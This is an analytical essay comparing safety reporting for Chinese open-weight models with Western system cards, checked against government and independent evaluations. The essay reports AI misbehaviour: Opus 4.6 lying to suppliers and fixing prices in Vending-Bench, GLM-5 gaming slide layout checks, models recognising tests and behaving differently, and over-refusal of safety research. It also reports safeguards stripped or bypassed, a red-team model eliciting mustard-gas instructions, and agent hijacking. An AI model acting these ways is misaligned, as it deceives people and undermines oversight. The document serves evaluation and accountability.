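Z.ai does well on the first half of the list. Its notes on settings are detailed enough for another team to repeat much of the testing. For ExploitBench, Z.ai allowed up to 300 rounds of interaction and credited the model with everything it achieved across three versions of each task, which reduces the risk of underestimating the model's abilities.

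The second half is weaker. Z.ai had its cyber scores before it announced the two-week delay, which was for further safety evaluation. The model card does not include the results of that evaluation, including how often the new safeguards stopped malicious requests, how many legitimate requests they blocked, and what the security partners found. Z.ai may have shared these results privately or published them elsewhere, but someone deciding whether to install the model from its Hugging Face page would not see them.

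The scores in the model card also match those that journalists reported in the days after the launch. Either the safety work left the model's abilities unchanged or Z.ai didn't repeat the tests afterwards. The card therefore contains no evidence that the safety work succeeded, though unchanged scores would not prove that it failed, because a safeguard can teach a model to decline some requests without reducing its skill.

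It is also unclear what could have stopped the release. Z.ai announced the two-week period before the evaluation was complete and did not publish what result would have made it wait longer. It may have carefully followed a private rule, but without knowing that rule, outsiders can't tell whether the model was released because it passed a demanding test or because the two weeks had ended.

People who host an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, as CAISI notes in its assessment of GLM-5.2. The most important evaluation for the public weights is therefore one that tests the model with its refusals removed. Z.ai doesn't state whether it ran such an evaluation.

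### What the companies promised in Seoul

Zhipu had already agreed in principle to set thresholds. In May 2024, it was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement that the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. MiniMax joined later. Alibaba and Moonshot did not sign.

The companies promised to assess the severe risks of their most advanced models, including before release, and to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised to explain how they would keep risks below the thresholds, and not to develop or release a model if no safeguard would be enough. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

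Neither Zhipu nor MiniMax appears to have published such a framework by the end of 2025. Either may have done so since, so it makes sense to search the company's website for "frontier safety framework" or "thresholds", in English and Chinese, before repeating the claim. The agreement lets companies withhold some details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. That might justify leaving out the exact tasks in a hacking test, but it hardly justifies publishing no framework at all.

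Zhipu could have announced in 2025 that it would not release the weights of any model that could take over an up-to-date browser without human help in more than a set share of attempts. If it had then published GLM-5.3's share next to that limit in August 2026, anyone could have checked whether it kept its word. Instead, readers have a score of 54.4% and can't tell what score Zhipu would have considered too high.

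In December 2024, Alibaba and 16 other Chinese companies signed weaker safety commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. These include commitments on safety teams and red-teaming, but not thresholds of the kind agreed in Seoul. Neither Alibaba nor Moonshot appears to have published thresholds of its own.

### Releases after GLM-5.3

Later releases followed Z.ai's example unevenly. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash scored 2.5 points below GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, yet MiniMax held back the model's weights for only four days in October. The close scores don't establish that M3.1 Flash was nearly as dangerous, because Z.ai's larger gains were in exploitation. But Z.ai's warning two months earlier gave MiniMax good reason to test exploitation too.

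Moonshot reported hacking scores for both the unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1 Pro (90.5%) and the public version (81%), so readers can see how much its safety measures lowered the score. They can't do this for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. But Moonshot has the same problem with thresholds as Z.ai. It is hard to see why 81% would be acceptable if 90.5% was not, unless the test problems that only the unrestricted version solved were much more dangerous than the rest.

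Alibaba kept the weights of its flagship, Qwen4-Max, private, so it did not have to justify releasing them. In December it published the much smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B, which needs a separate justification because keeping Qwen4-Max private does not limit the use of the smaller model.

Z.ai repeated the approach with GLM-5.4, and MiniMax adopted it for M4. MiniMax also used third-party reviewers in addition to its own reviews. An outside review could be stronger evidence than anything Z.ai published about GLM-5.3 if MiniMax names the reviewers, publishes their findings and has them test the version people will download.

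## Comparing a technical report with a Western system card

In February 2026, Zhipu and Anthropic each released a major model. Zhipu described GLM-5 in a long technical report, and Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 in a long system card. Technical reports and system cards come from different traditions, so some of the difference between the two documents comes from their genre rather than from how much each company worries about danger.

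### Where the two kinds of document come from

Technical reports resemble ordinary research papers, and American companies used to write them much as Chinese companies do now. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), described the training data and listed scores on dozens of tests. A few pages near the end covered misuse, bias and energy use.

Model cards were much smaller when Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed them in 2019. Each card would be a page or two long and state what the model was for and how its accuracy varied between groups of people. One of their examples was a card for a program that detects smiles in photographs, which gave error rates by age and gender. They wanted to stop people from using a model for a job it did badly, not to assess whether it could help build a weapon.

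OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave readers far more information about risk than they had for GPT-3. It described what more than 50 outside experts found when they probed the model for harmful behaviour, and how the model's answers changed after safety training. It is called a system card because it also covers the filters and usage rules around the model. The technical report published with it gave far less engineering detail than OpenAI had provided for GPT-3. OpenAI refused to disclose the model's size, architecture or training method, citing competition and safety.

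The terms "model card" and "system card" still cause confusion, even among the people who write these documents. In the public list of corrections to its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed "model card" to "system card" on page 13 on 6 February. In an entry four days later, it called the equivalent document for Claude Opus 4.5 a "model card".

### Counting the pages

The Opus 4.6 system card has 212 pages. The GLM-5 report has about 40, or 30 without the contributors, references and appendices. The table gives rough shares of the main text for GLM-5 and of the whole document for Opus 4.6.

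| Subject | GLM-5 report | Opus 4.6 system card |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training and hardware | About 22 pages (73%) | About 2 pages (1%) |
| Ability | About 8 pages (27%) | 30 pages (14%) |
| Harmful behaviour and dangerous capabilities | None | 150 pages (71%) |
| How the company decided to release the model | None | 5 pages (2%) |
| The model's own possible welfare | None | 8 pages (4%) |
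| Contents, introduction and appendix | Counted in the first row | 17 pages (8%) |

Page counts are a crude measure, because Anthropic's pages hold less text and many charts, but differences in layout don't explain the counts of zero. The GLM-5 report has no numbered section on safety, and its evaluation chapter has no test of refusals.

The part of Zhipu's report closest to a system card is its account of general reinforcement learning, which aimed for correct answers, emotional intelligence and good performance on particular tasks such as translation. Correctness includes not making up facts, which Anthropic treats as a safety matter under honesty. Zhipu does not list harmlessness as an aim, although labellers had compared answers for safety when the company trained GLM-4.5.

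In Anthropic's system card, 68 of the 150 pages cover alignment, which here means whether the model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, deceives people or sabotages work. The reports discussed so far from the four Chinese developers contain nothing comparable.

Both companies have since replaced these models. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and Zhipu has released GLM-5.4. The February documents are useful for comparing the two genres, but not for judging how safe the current models are.

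### The same tests for different purposes

Zhipu's report describes for engineers how the company built the model and how well it writes software. Anthropic's card is an argument about whether the company could release its model, and with which safeguards. The difference is clearest where both companies used the same test.

Both documents report results on CyberGym, the benchmark of known software flaws. Zhipu lists it under coding, next to tests of bug fixing. GLM-5 scored 43.2%, up from 23.5% for GLM-4.7, which Zhipu calls a significant improvement. Opus 4.6 scored 66%. Anthropic also lists the test among the model's abilities, but it uses the result again in its assessment of cyber risk, where it concludes that its existing hacking tests have become too easy to track further progress. It responded with new tools for detecting misuse and said it might block malicious traffic. Zhipu had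 come to interpret such scores in a similar way by August, when it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3.

Vending-Bench 2 allows an even better comparison because the same outside company, Andon Labs, ran it for both developers. A model manages a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. GLM-5 finished with $4,432, which is all Zhipu reports about the outcome.

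Opus 4.6 set a record on the same benchmark, and Andon Labs also told Anthropic how the model had behaved. It lied to suppliers, tried to fix prices with rival sellers at $2.50 for snacks and soft drinks, and told a customer to expect a refund that it then considered not paying, reasoning that "every dollar counts". Its instructions were to do what it took to maximise profits, which invites this sort of conduct, and Anthropic warns customers to be careful with such wording. GLM-5's bank balance doesn't show whether it ran its business honestly.

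The two companies also treat reward hacking differently. This is when a model scores well in training without doing the job properly. When Zhipu trained GLM-5 to make slides, the model learned to pass layout checks by cutting off text that was too long and manipulating the spacing. Zhipu fixed the software that drew the slides, which was sensible, and its explanation would help anyone training a similar model. Anthropic covers reward hacking in its alignment assessment, because a model that cheats on a layout check might also cheat on something more important.

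Some of Anthropic's evidence has no counterpart in the GLM-5 report. In a small pilot, Anthropic had another AI model try to provoke bad behaviour from Opus 4.6 while it used office software on a simulated desktop. The other model got Opus 4.6 to fill a spreadsheet with detailed instructions for making mustard gas. Anthropic concludes that its usual training probably works less well when the model operates a computer than when it chats. The same weakness would matter in GLM-5, which is also meant to work as an agent. Zhipu devotes about six pages of its report to training it for that.

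Zhipu's staff certainly knew what a system card was, since they applied corrections proposed in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 to τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark.

### What outside testers contributed

Outsiders contributed to both documents. In Zhipu's report, they measured ability. The report includes results from Andon Labs, from SWE-rebench, which keeps collecting new programming problems, and from a website where users vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic also gave outsiders early access to look for dangers.

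The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent three working days testing whether an early version of Opus 4.6 would sabotage research on AI safety. It found no sabotage, but warned that this might not mean much because the model was good at recognising tests. When shown one real conversation and one simulated one, the model identified the simulation 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The institute also found an improvement over the two earlier Claude models, which refused to help with about 60% of safety research tasks, while Opus 4.6 refused 26%.

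Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, received one version of the model on 24 January and another on 26 January. It saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo decided it would learn little without many more experiments and declined to give a formal assessment. In the summary Anthropic published, Apollo states that its work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

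AISI, by contrast, found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, down from about 11% for its predecessors. The two groups probably used different scenarios and may have had different versions of the model. A reader who saw only one of these results would think the matter was more settled than it was.

A list of outside testers in a system card doesn't show that they approved the model. It helps to check how long they had, which version they tested and what they concluded. Anthropic gives these details. The testing here lasted three days, used early versions of the model and, in one case, reached no conclusion.

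### Thresholds and the decision to release

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that a model needs once it crosses them. The two thresholds that mattered most for Opus 4.6 were the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic and the ability to substantially help a moderately funded state programme for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

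Anthropic decided that the model had crossed neither, and released it under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards. Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, another internal team criticised the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision.

The evidence on automated research is much less reassuring than the conclusion. For each test, Anthropic had chosen a threshold score below which it could be confident that the model was not yet capable enough to worry about. Opus 4.6 scored above that threshold on several tests.

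| Test | Level set in advance | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a small program for AI chips | 100 times | 427 times at best |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Scaled-down research tasks | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Hard software repairs | 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 of 45 |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 66% |

When a model passes one of these levels, Anthropic can no longer use the test to rule out that it could replace a researcher, but passing doesn't show that it can. Anthropic therefore relied on judgement. It surveyed 16 of its employees, and none believed that Opus 4.6 could fully automate a researcher's job with the tools available now or soon, though some thought it might with sufficiently powerful tools. Anthropic also found that the model still failed at many real tasks that a junior researcher would find easy.

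This is a weak basis for an important decision, because the sample was only sixteen people and they all worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Anthropic is retiring some of the tests that became too easy for Opus 4.6. That is reasonable if the tests no longer reveal anything, but it also removed a limit at about the time the model reached it. As a further precaution, the company had promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage by any frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February, shortly after the launch.

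The biological evidence is also mixed. In one trial, people with the model did about twice as well at a creative planning task as those without it, but experts did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed. In another, the laboratory protocols people wrote with the model's help still contained errors that would make them fail. Anthropic says it was less sure about this threshold than it would like.

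Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking. Opus 4.6 solved nearly every task in one standard set when allowed 30 attempts at each, and no rule determined how the company should respond. Zhipu would be in much the same position six months later with GLM-5.3.

Zhipu's GLM-5 report has no thresholds and does not explain how the company decided to release the model. A section headed "Easter Eggs" describes how Zhipu first offered GLM-5 anonymously, under the name Pony Alpha, on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Zhipu wanted, and got, opinions that didn't depend on its name or nationality. Of the users who guessed who had made the model, a quarter thought it was a new Claude model and a fifth thought it was from DeepSeek. During the experiment, users could not look up how the developer had tested the model for safety, because the developer's identity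 was not public.

### What engineers learn from a technical report

The two pages on training in the Opus 4.6 card cover the general sources of the data, the cutoff date for the web data (May 2025) and the broad types of training. They omit the number of parameters and the amount of data, and don't give enough detail for an engineer to build a model.

Zhipu's report gives a lot of detail that an engineer could use. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and uses about 40 billion of them for each token. The report gives the number of layers, the learning rates and the formula for reinforcement learning. It also includes lessons that must have taken a lot of computing time to learn. The model has to select the most relevant pieces of earlier text, and when Zhipu used a fast selection method that could give slightly different results on identical input, training collapsed after a few steps. A slower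 method that always gave the same result solved the problem.

Other model builders benefit most from this, including Zhipu's competitors. Companies that want to run GLM-5 can use the section on seven makes of Chinese chip. The training recipe is a more valuable disclosure than the architecture and parameter count because, unlike them, it can't be read from an open-weight model's files.

Safety researchers and governments can also use some of the training details in a technical report. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. Zhipu used 1.55 trillion tokens in the middle stage of GLM-5's training, which extended the length of text the model can handle. With 40 billion active parameters, that stage took about 6 × 40 billion × 1.55 trillion, or 3.7 × 10²³, operations. The European Union's AI Act uses total training computation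 as one sign that a model may pose systemic risk, so figures like these help outsiders work out which rules apply. People outside Anthropic would have to guess to make the same estimate for Opus 4.6.

### OpenAI's open-weight model

Comparing GLM-5 with Opus 4.6 is unfair in one way, because several of the safeguards in the Opus 4.6 system card work only because Anthropic runs the model on its own service. A closer match is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters that OpenAI released in August 2025.

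OpenAI deliberately went back to the older name "model card" for the document accompanying its gpt-oss models. The *gpt-oss model card* explains that many different people will build the models into their own systems and make their own safety decisions, so OpenAI could describe the models but not the systems around them. OpenAI warns that some developers will have to add safeguards to match the protections built into its own products.

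The default version of the larger gpt-oss model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI self-improvement. Since people can retrain an open-weight model, OpenAI also tested a copy it had modified as a determined attacker might. Outside experts reviewed the method, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss*. *gpt-oss, OpenAI's first open weights models since GPT-2* reports that the copy had extra training in biology and cybersecurity and still fell short of "High" in both.

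This evidence shows that a developer can test the worst case before releasing weights and publish the conclusion without giving attackers instructions. The public documents for GLM-5 and GLM-5.3 lack evidence of this kind.

The result has limits, though, because OpenAI defined "High" itself and its modified copy shows only what its own team managed at the time. Someone with better data or newer training methods might get further, and the weights will still be available when those methods arrive. The result also can't be applied to other open-weight models. The larger gpt-oss model has less than a sixth of GLM-5's parameters, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are far more capable than anything available in August 2025.

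### Exceptions on both sides

Western companies do not always publish thorough safety documents. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. People were using the Google and xAI models for weeks before they could read the developers' accounts of the risks.

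A technical report can also cover a model's dangers. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models describes their architecture and training in detail, but it also reports experiments on whether the largest model helped people plan chemical or biological attacks, or carry out cyberattacks, compared with people who had only the internet. Zhipu could have added a similar chapter to its GLM-5 report without changing the rest.

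Xiaomi, a Chinese company best known for its phones, has published a separate safety document for its MiMo language model. The *MiMo Model Safety Analysis Report*, dated 2025, covers 500 test scenarios on subjects such as self-harm, fraud and drugs. MiMo broke the safety rules in 15.2% of cases, compared with 25.5% for the worst of the three models tested. Xiaomi also measured how often each model annoyed people with needless refusals and lectures, and acknowledges that MiMo did worst on this measure.

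This document is more candid than many. It reports a failure rate of 15.2% and includes an example in which the company's own model wrote phishing code.

Unfortunately, the document is careless enough to make the numbers hard to trust:

- Xiaomi writes that it tested MiMo and two other models, then refers to "all 4 models". The 14,340 judgements it collected divide evenly by both three and four, so they don't settle the question.
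- It mentions eight categories of threat and lists seven.
- In one example, MiMo and another model recognise a malicious request. A few lines later, every model has failed to.
- A rate of 25.5% can't come from 500 scenarios counted once each, since that would be 127.5 scenarios. The percentages may refer to individual judgements instead.

Xiaomi doesn't name the models it compared with MiMo, so others can't repeat the comparison. The document also has no thresholds and no dangerous-capability evaluation. Although it is a separate document devoted to safety, its content is closer to Moonshot's red-team table for Kimi K2 than to a system card. It would be misleading to treat Xiaomi and Anthropic as equivalent because both publish safety reports.

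### How far to trust the longer document

The 212 pages on Opus 4.6 are still Anthropic's account of its own product. The company chose the tests and ran nearly all of them. In its main behavioural audit, a version of Claude Opus 4.5 provoked Opus 4.6 and then graded its conduct. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to find faults in the software that was testing it, because the team was short of time. The company considers the risk small in this case, but acknowledges that a misaligned model could exploit such an arrangement.

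A system card's length can also mislead readers. Few people will read all 212 pages. A journalist on a deadline will probably rely on the summary, where Anthropic calls the model's overall safety profile "very good", and miss the mustard gas spreadsheet on page 114.

A detailed account still gives other people claims to check. CyberGym is public, so anyone who pays for access to Opus 4.6 can try to reproduce its score of 66%. Anthropic also ran Petri, a free tool for auditing models' behaviour, on its own models and its competitors', with judges from three companies. Others can run Petri and see whether they get the same ranking. It was also easy to check that Anthropic kept its promise of a sabotage report.

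The system card's list of corrections is also useful, though less so. Between February and March, Anthropic lowered three of the model's scores by a fraction of a point after finding that the model had reached some answers by cheating or in other unintended ways. The changes hardly matter, but readers can see what changed and why.

Readers have to take other claims on trust. Outsiders can't rerun the private research tasks, interview the 16 employees, or get the version of Opus 4.6 without safety training, which Anthropic used for its most important biological tests. The answers to private tests are less likely to leak into training data, but readers have to depend on the developer. Chinese researchers have raised the same problem. The programme notes for Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a podcast episode with a segment on 60 system cards, refer to a "worrying turn toward closed benchmarks".

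Zhipu published no claims about whether GLM-5 has dangerous capabilities, so outsiders have none to confirm or refute. But anyone with enough hardware can download the model, train away its refusals and test for such capabilities without Zhipu's permission. Somebody has to pay for that work, and it can start only once the weights are public, too late for a bad result to stop the release.

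## Checking the reports against outside tests

In 2026, two governments, a nonprofit, a security company, a competitor and several groups of researchers tested models from these developers. Their results support some of the developers' claims, undercut others and cover subjects that the developers left out. There is far more evidence about Zhipu and Moonshot than about Alibaba and MiniMax, and none of the tests described here covers Qwen4-Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.4 or M4.

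### Matching a test to a release

A search should start with the exact name of the model plus "evaluation", "assessment" or "red team". Versions are easy to confuse, because Zhipu released GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 within about six months. EuroSafeAI's *AI Safety Alignment Certificate*, for example, rates GLM-5 but not the two later versions, so its score of 63 out of 100 should not be quoted for GLM-5.3. That score is also the average of four marks, and quoting it alone would leave out the 0 for resisting historical revisionism. The other marks are 96 for resisting political harms, 82 for resisting authoritarianism and 73 for human rights.

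Readers also need to know whether the tester used the company's service or the weights. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI, a US government tester, downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It warns that Z.ai's API might give different results, especially on safeguards. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, on science and mathematics, to make sure it had set the model up properly, because a badly configured model can look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

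*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 in two setups. The first was Moonshot's own service, with a filter and with reasoning turned on. The second ran the official weights on another company's servers, with no filter and with reasoning turned off. The comparison is a useful idea, but a difference between the two could come from the filter, the reasoning or the host. To isolate the filter, a tester would have to keep the reasoning setting the same.

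The reader can then compare each result with what the developer wrote on the same subject. CAISI's assessment makes this easy because each chapter has a row for the developer's own results. According to CAISI, Z.ai had made claims about GLM-5.2's coding but had reported no results for its hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. This fills in some of the GLM-5.2 cells that are still unknown after a search of the developer's documents.

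It also helps to know who the testers are and who pays them. A competitor's result can be correct, but it is more convincing if a tester without the same interest finds something similar.

### Kimi K2.5 and the closed models

Moonshot's red-team table for Kimi K2 compared it only with other open-weight models. *An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5*, from April 2026, tests a later version and includes closed models. The testers compared K2.5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2, according to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*. Their tests covered hacking, misaligned behaviour and requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

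K2.5 had similar abilities to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 but refused fewer of the dangerous requests. Either finding alone would be less worrying, since a weak model that answers everything is not much use to someone making a weapon. K2.5 also scored worse on misaligned behaviour. It flattered users more, followed harmful system prompts more willingly, and cooperated more with attempts to misuse it.

In one demonstration, a tester weakened K2.5's refusals in about ten hours, using less than $500 of computing. The share of harmful requests that the model refused fell from 100% to 5%, and it kept its main abilities. Although the unmodified K2.5 refused every harmful request in this test, it refused weapons-related requests less often than its rivals in another. This is most likely because the prompts in this test were more obviously harmful, which is another reason not to rely on a single refusal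 score.

GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are available only through services, so filters in those services may account for some of their refusals. Some of the testers came from the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research scheme run by Anthropic, which makes Opus 4.5. Others came from Brown University, Imperial College London, the research centre Constellation and elsewhere. Anyone can download K2.5 and repeat the tests, so the connection to Anthropic is less of a problem than it would be for a closed model.

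The results on misaligned behaviour should be read with more caution than those on refusals. Neo Research, an AI safety lab in Singapore, adapted a misalignment test from Anthropic and found that several Chinese models recognised that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026) gives Kimi's rate of test awareness as 60%. MEXC is a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news, so it is best to check the original research to see which Kimi model was tested. If K2.5 behaves better when it recognises a test, its true behaviour could be worse than the April evaluation suggests.

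### What CAISI found about GLM-5.2

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and the US government regards China as a rival in AI. CAISI could be tempted to exaggerate the danger of Chinese models or understate their capabilities. But its July assessment of GLM-5.2 contains findings that serve neither aim, and it describes its methods in more detail than most outside testers do.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed, judging GLM-5.2 to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. It still considered GLM-5.2 to be probably the strongest open-weight model at its release.

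| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (coding, public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (coding, private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking, public) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (hacking, public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

On PortBench, the model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI wrote the test and has not published it, so the tasks are unlikely to be in any model's training data. GLM-5.2 scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 on PortBench and 12 points below it on the public coding test. The wider gap may mean that public tests overstate GLM-5.2's ability, but this compares only two tests, and PortBench may simply suit the American models.

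CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for somebody else. None of the 31 publicly available attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2 when they were planted in simulated emails, calendars and documents. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test was much narrower, covering only one malicious task and one way of delivering it. The results are still encouraging for people who want GLM-5.2 to read their email, and Z.ai had not reported them.

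The results on biology were less reassuring. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones, and in more detail. CAISI counted an answer as compliance whether or not it was correct, so the test measured how willing the model was to answer, not how much it could help.

CAISI's comparison with American models doesn't show that Z.ai's safety training was worse than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with their developers' filters on, and tested GLM-5.2 with no added filter. This is realistic, because someone who runs GLM-5.2 at home has no filter either. But to compare the safety training, CAISI would have to test all the models without filters, or compare GLM-5.2 with an American open-weight model such as gpt-oss.

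CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since it tested only what people could achieve with prompts.

### Why SaferAI seems to contradict CAISI

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, tested GLM-5.2 the same summer. The model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests. The two findings can both be true because the tests used different tasks.

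| Test | What GLM-5.2 received | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, malicious requests | 30 single requests with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose | Refused most |
| CAISI, exploit development | 10 ExploitBench tasks, each with up to 300 rounds of work | Refused none |
| SaferAI | Offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks | Refused none |

GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend more on the stated purpose of a request than on the work requested. CAISI similarly concludes that the safeguards don't fully prevent the model from helping with attacks when the user doesn't state a malicious aim. Since attackers don't have to state one, SaferAI's result and CAISI's second result are probably better guides to the help an attacker could get.

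The two groups' results differ a little more on biology. GLM-5.2 declined some of CAISI's questions but none of SaferAI's tasks. CAISI chose its questions for their sensitivity, whereas a dual-use task can look like ordinary laboratory work. UK AISI's experience was similar to SaferAI's, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's tests of recent open-weight models as "largely unimpeded by safeguards".

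SaferAI also placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. But Opus 4.7's hacking score isn't a fair measure of its ability, because it refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the benchmark. CAISI avoided this problem in its capability tests by using versions of the American models with their filters disabled. It rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability equal to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

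The refusals by Opus 4.7 are also a mixed result for Anthropic. Safeguards strict enough to stop SaferAI may also stop a company from checking its own network, as happened to Hugging Face during the July break-in. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated and argues that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". SaferAI is therefore advocating a policy as well as testing models, but its finding of no refusals doesn't depend on its opinion, since CAISI also found no refusals on exploit development.

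### Kimi K3, four days before its weights

The American and British institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, while K3's weights were still private. They don't specify whether they used Moonshot's service, another host or an early copy, but they say K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of hacking tests.

K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In 41 tasks, it never reached the final stage, which is running arbitrary code on the target. The best models reached it in an average of 20 tasks. By the formula used for refusal tests, zero successes in 41 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, so K3 may still be able to do this occasionally.

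In the other test, K3 had to attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | Not given | 1 | 6 and 7 |

K3's one complete attack is the more important result for judging danger, because an attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to work. With so few attempts, though, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network gave K3 advantages it may not have on a real one: there were no defenders, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the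 designers had deliberately included a route to the end.

The institutes also stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, but someone running K3 on their own hardware could let it continue. This limit makes K3 look weaker, while the lack of defenders makes it look stronger, and readers can't tell from the assessment which effect is larger.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Knowing how the institutes accessed the model would clarify which safeguards they tested. If they used Moonshot's service, any filter on it failed to intervene. If they used an early copy, the finding concerns only the model's training.

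Irregular's tests of K3 are a good check on the governments' tests because Irregular used different tasks and ran the model itself. It found K3 strong on small, well-defined hacking problems. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any scenario in CyScenarioBench, the company's set of multi-stage attacks, where GLM-5.2 had completed none. On the hardest set, which requires finding unknown flaws in real software, K3 made progress but had no confirmed success. These results place K3 above GLM-5.2 and below the best closed models, the same order as in the governments' tests. Irregular sells security testing and gives no success rates for K3, so its findings are better evidence for this order than for the size of any gap between the models.

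Z.ai's own ExploitBench figures from August, 32.2% for K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, are also nearly identical to the governments' scores. This suggests that Z.ai did not understate a rival's score to make GLM-5.3 look better, unless it copied numbers that were already public. CAISI, working alone, had earlier measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so a three-point difference on this benchmark may be due only to the test set-up.

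Assessments, like technical reports, can change after publication. The institutes updated theirs on 12 August. Forkast, a news site, quotes the assessment as finding that K3 helped with hacking "without pushback", but the updated text does not contain that phrase. The institutes may have removed it, or Forkast may have taken it from somewhere else. An archived copy of the original assessment would show whether the phrase was there.

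### GLM-5.3 after the two-week delay

Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 has no results for the controls that the company worked on during the delay. Outsiders have since supplied some.

Irregular tested the released version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The model refused none of the tasks in 13 attack scenarios and completed three of the scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* adds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the tests were not identical.

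*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never bypassed those of the Claude models tested. Anthropic sells a competing model and had restricted its own hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, so this conclusion favours both its products and its policy. The paper also compares a filtered service with a downloadable model. But Irregular's finding of no refusals supports the conclusion, and Z.ai's model card contains no evidence against either finding. Any safeguards Z.ai added during the two weeks don't seem to have made the public weights much harder to misuse.

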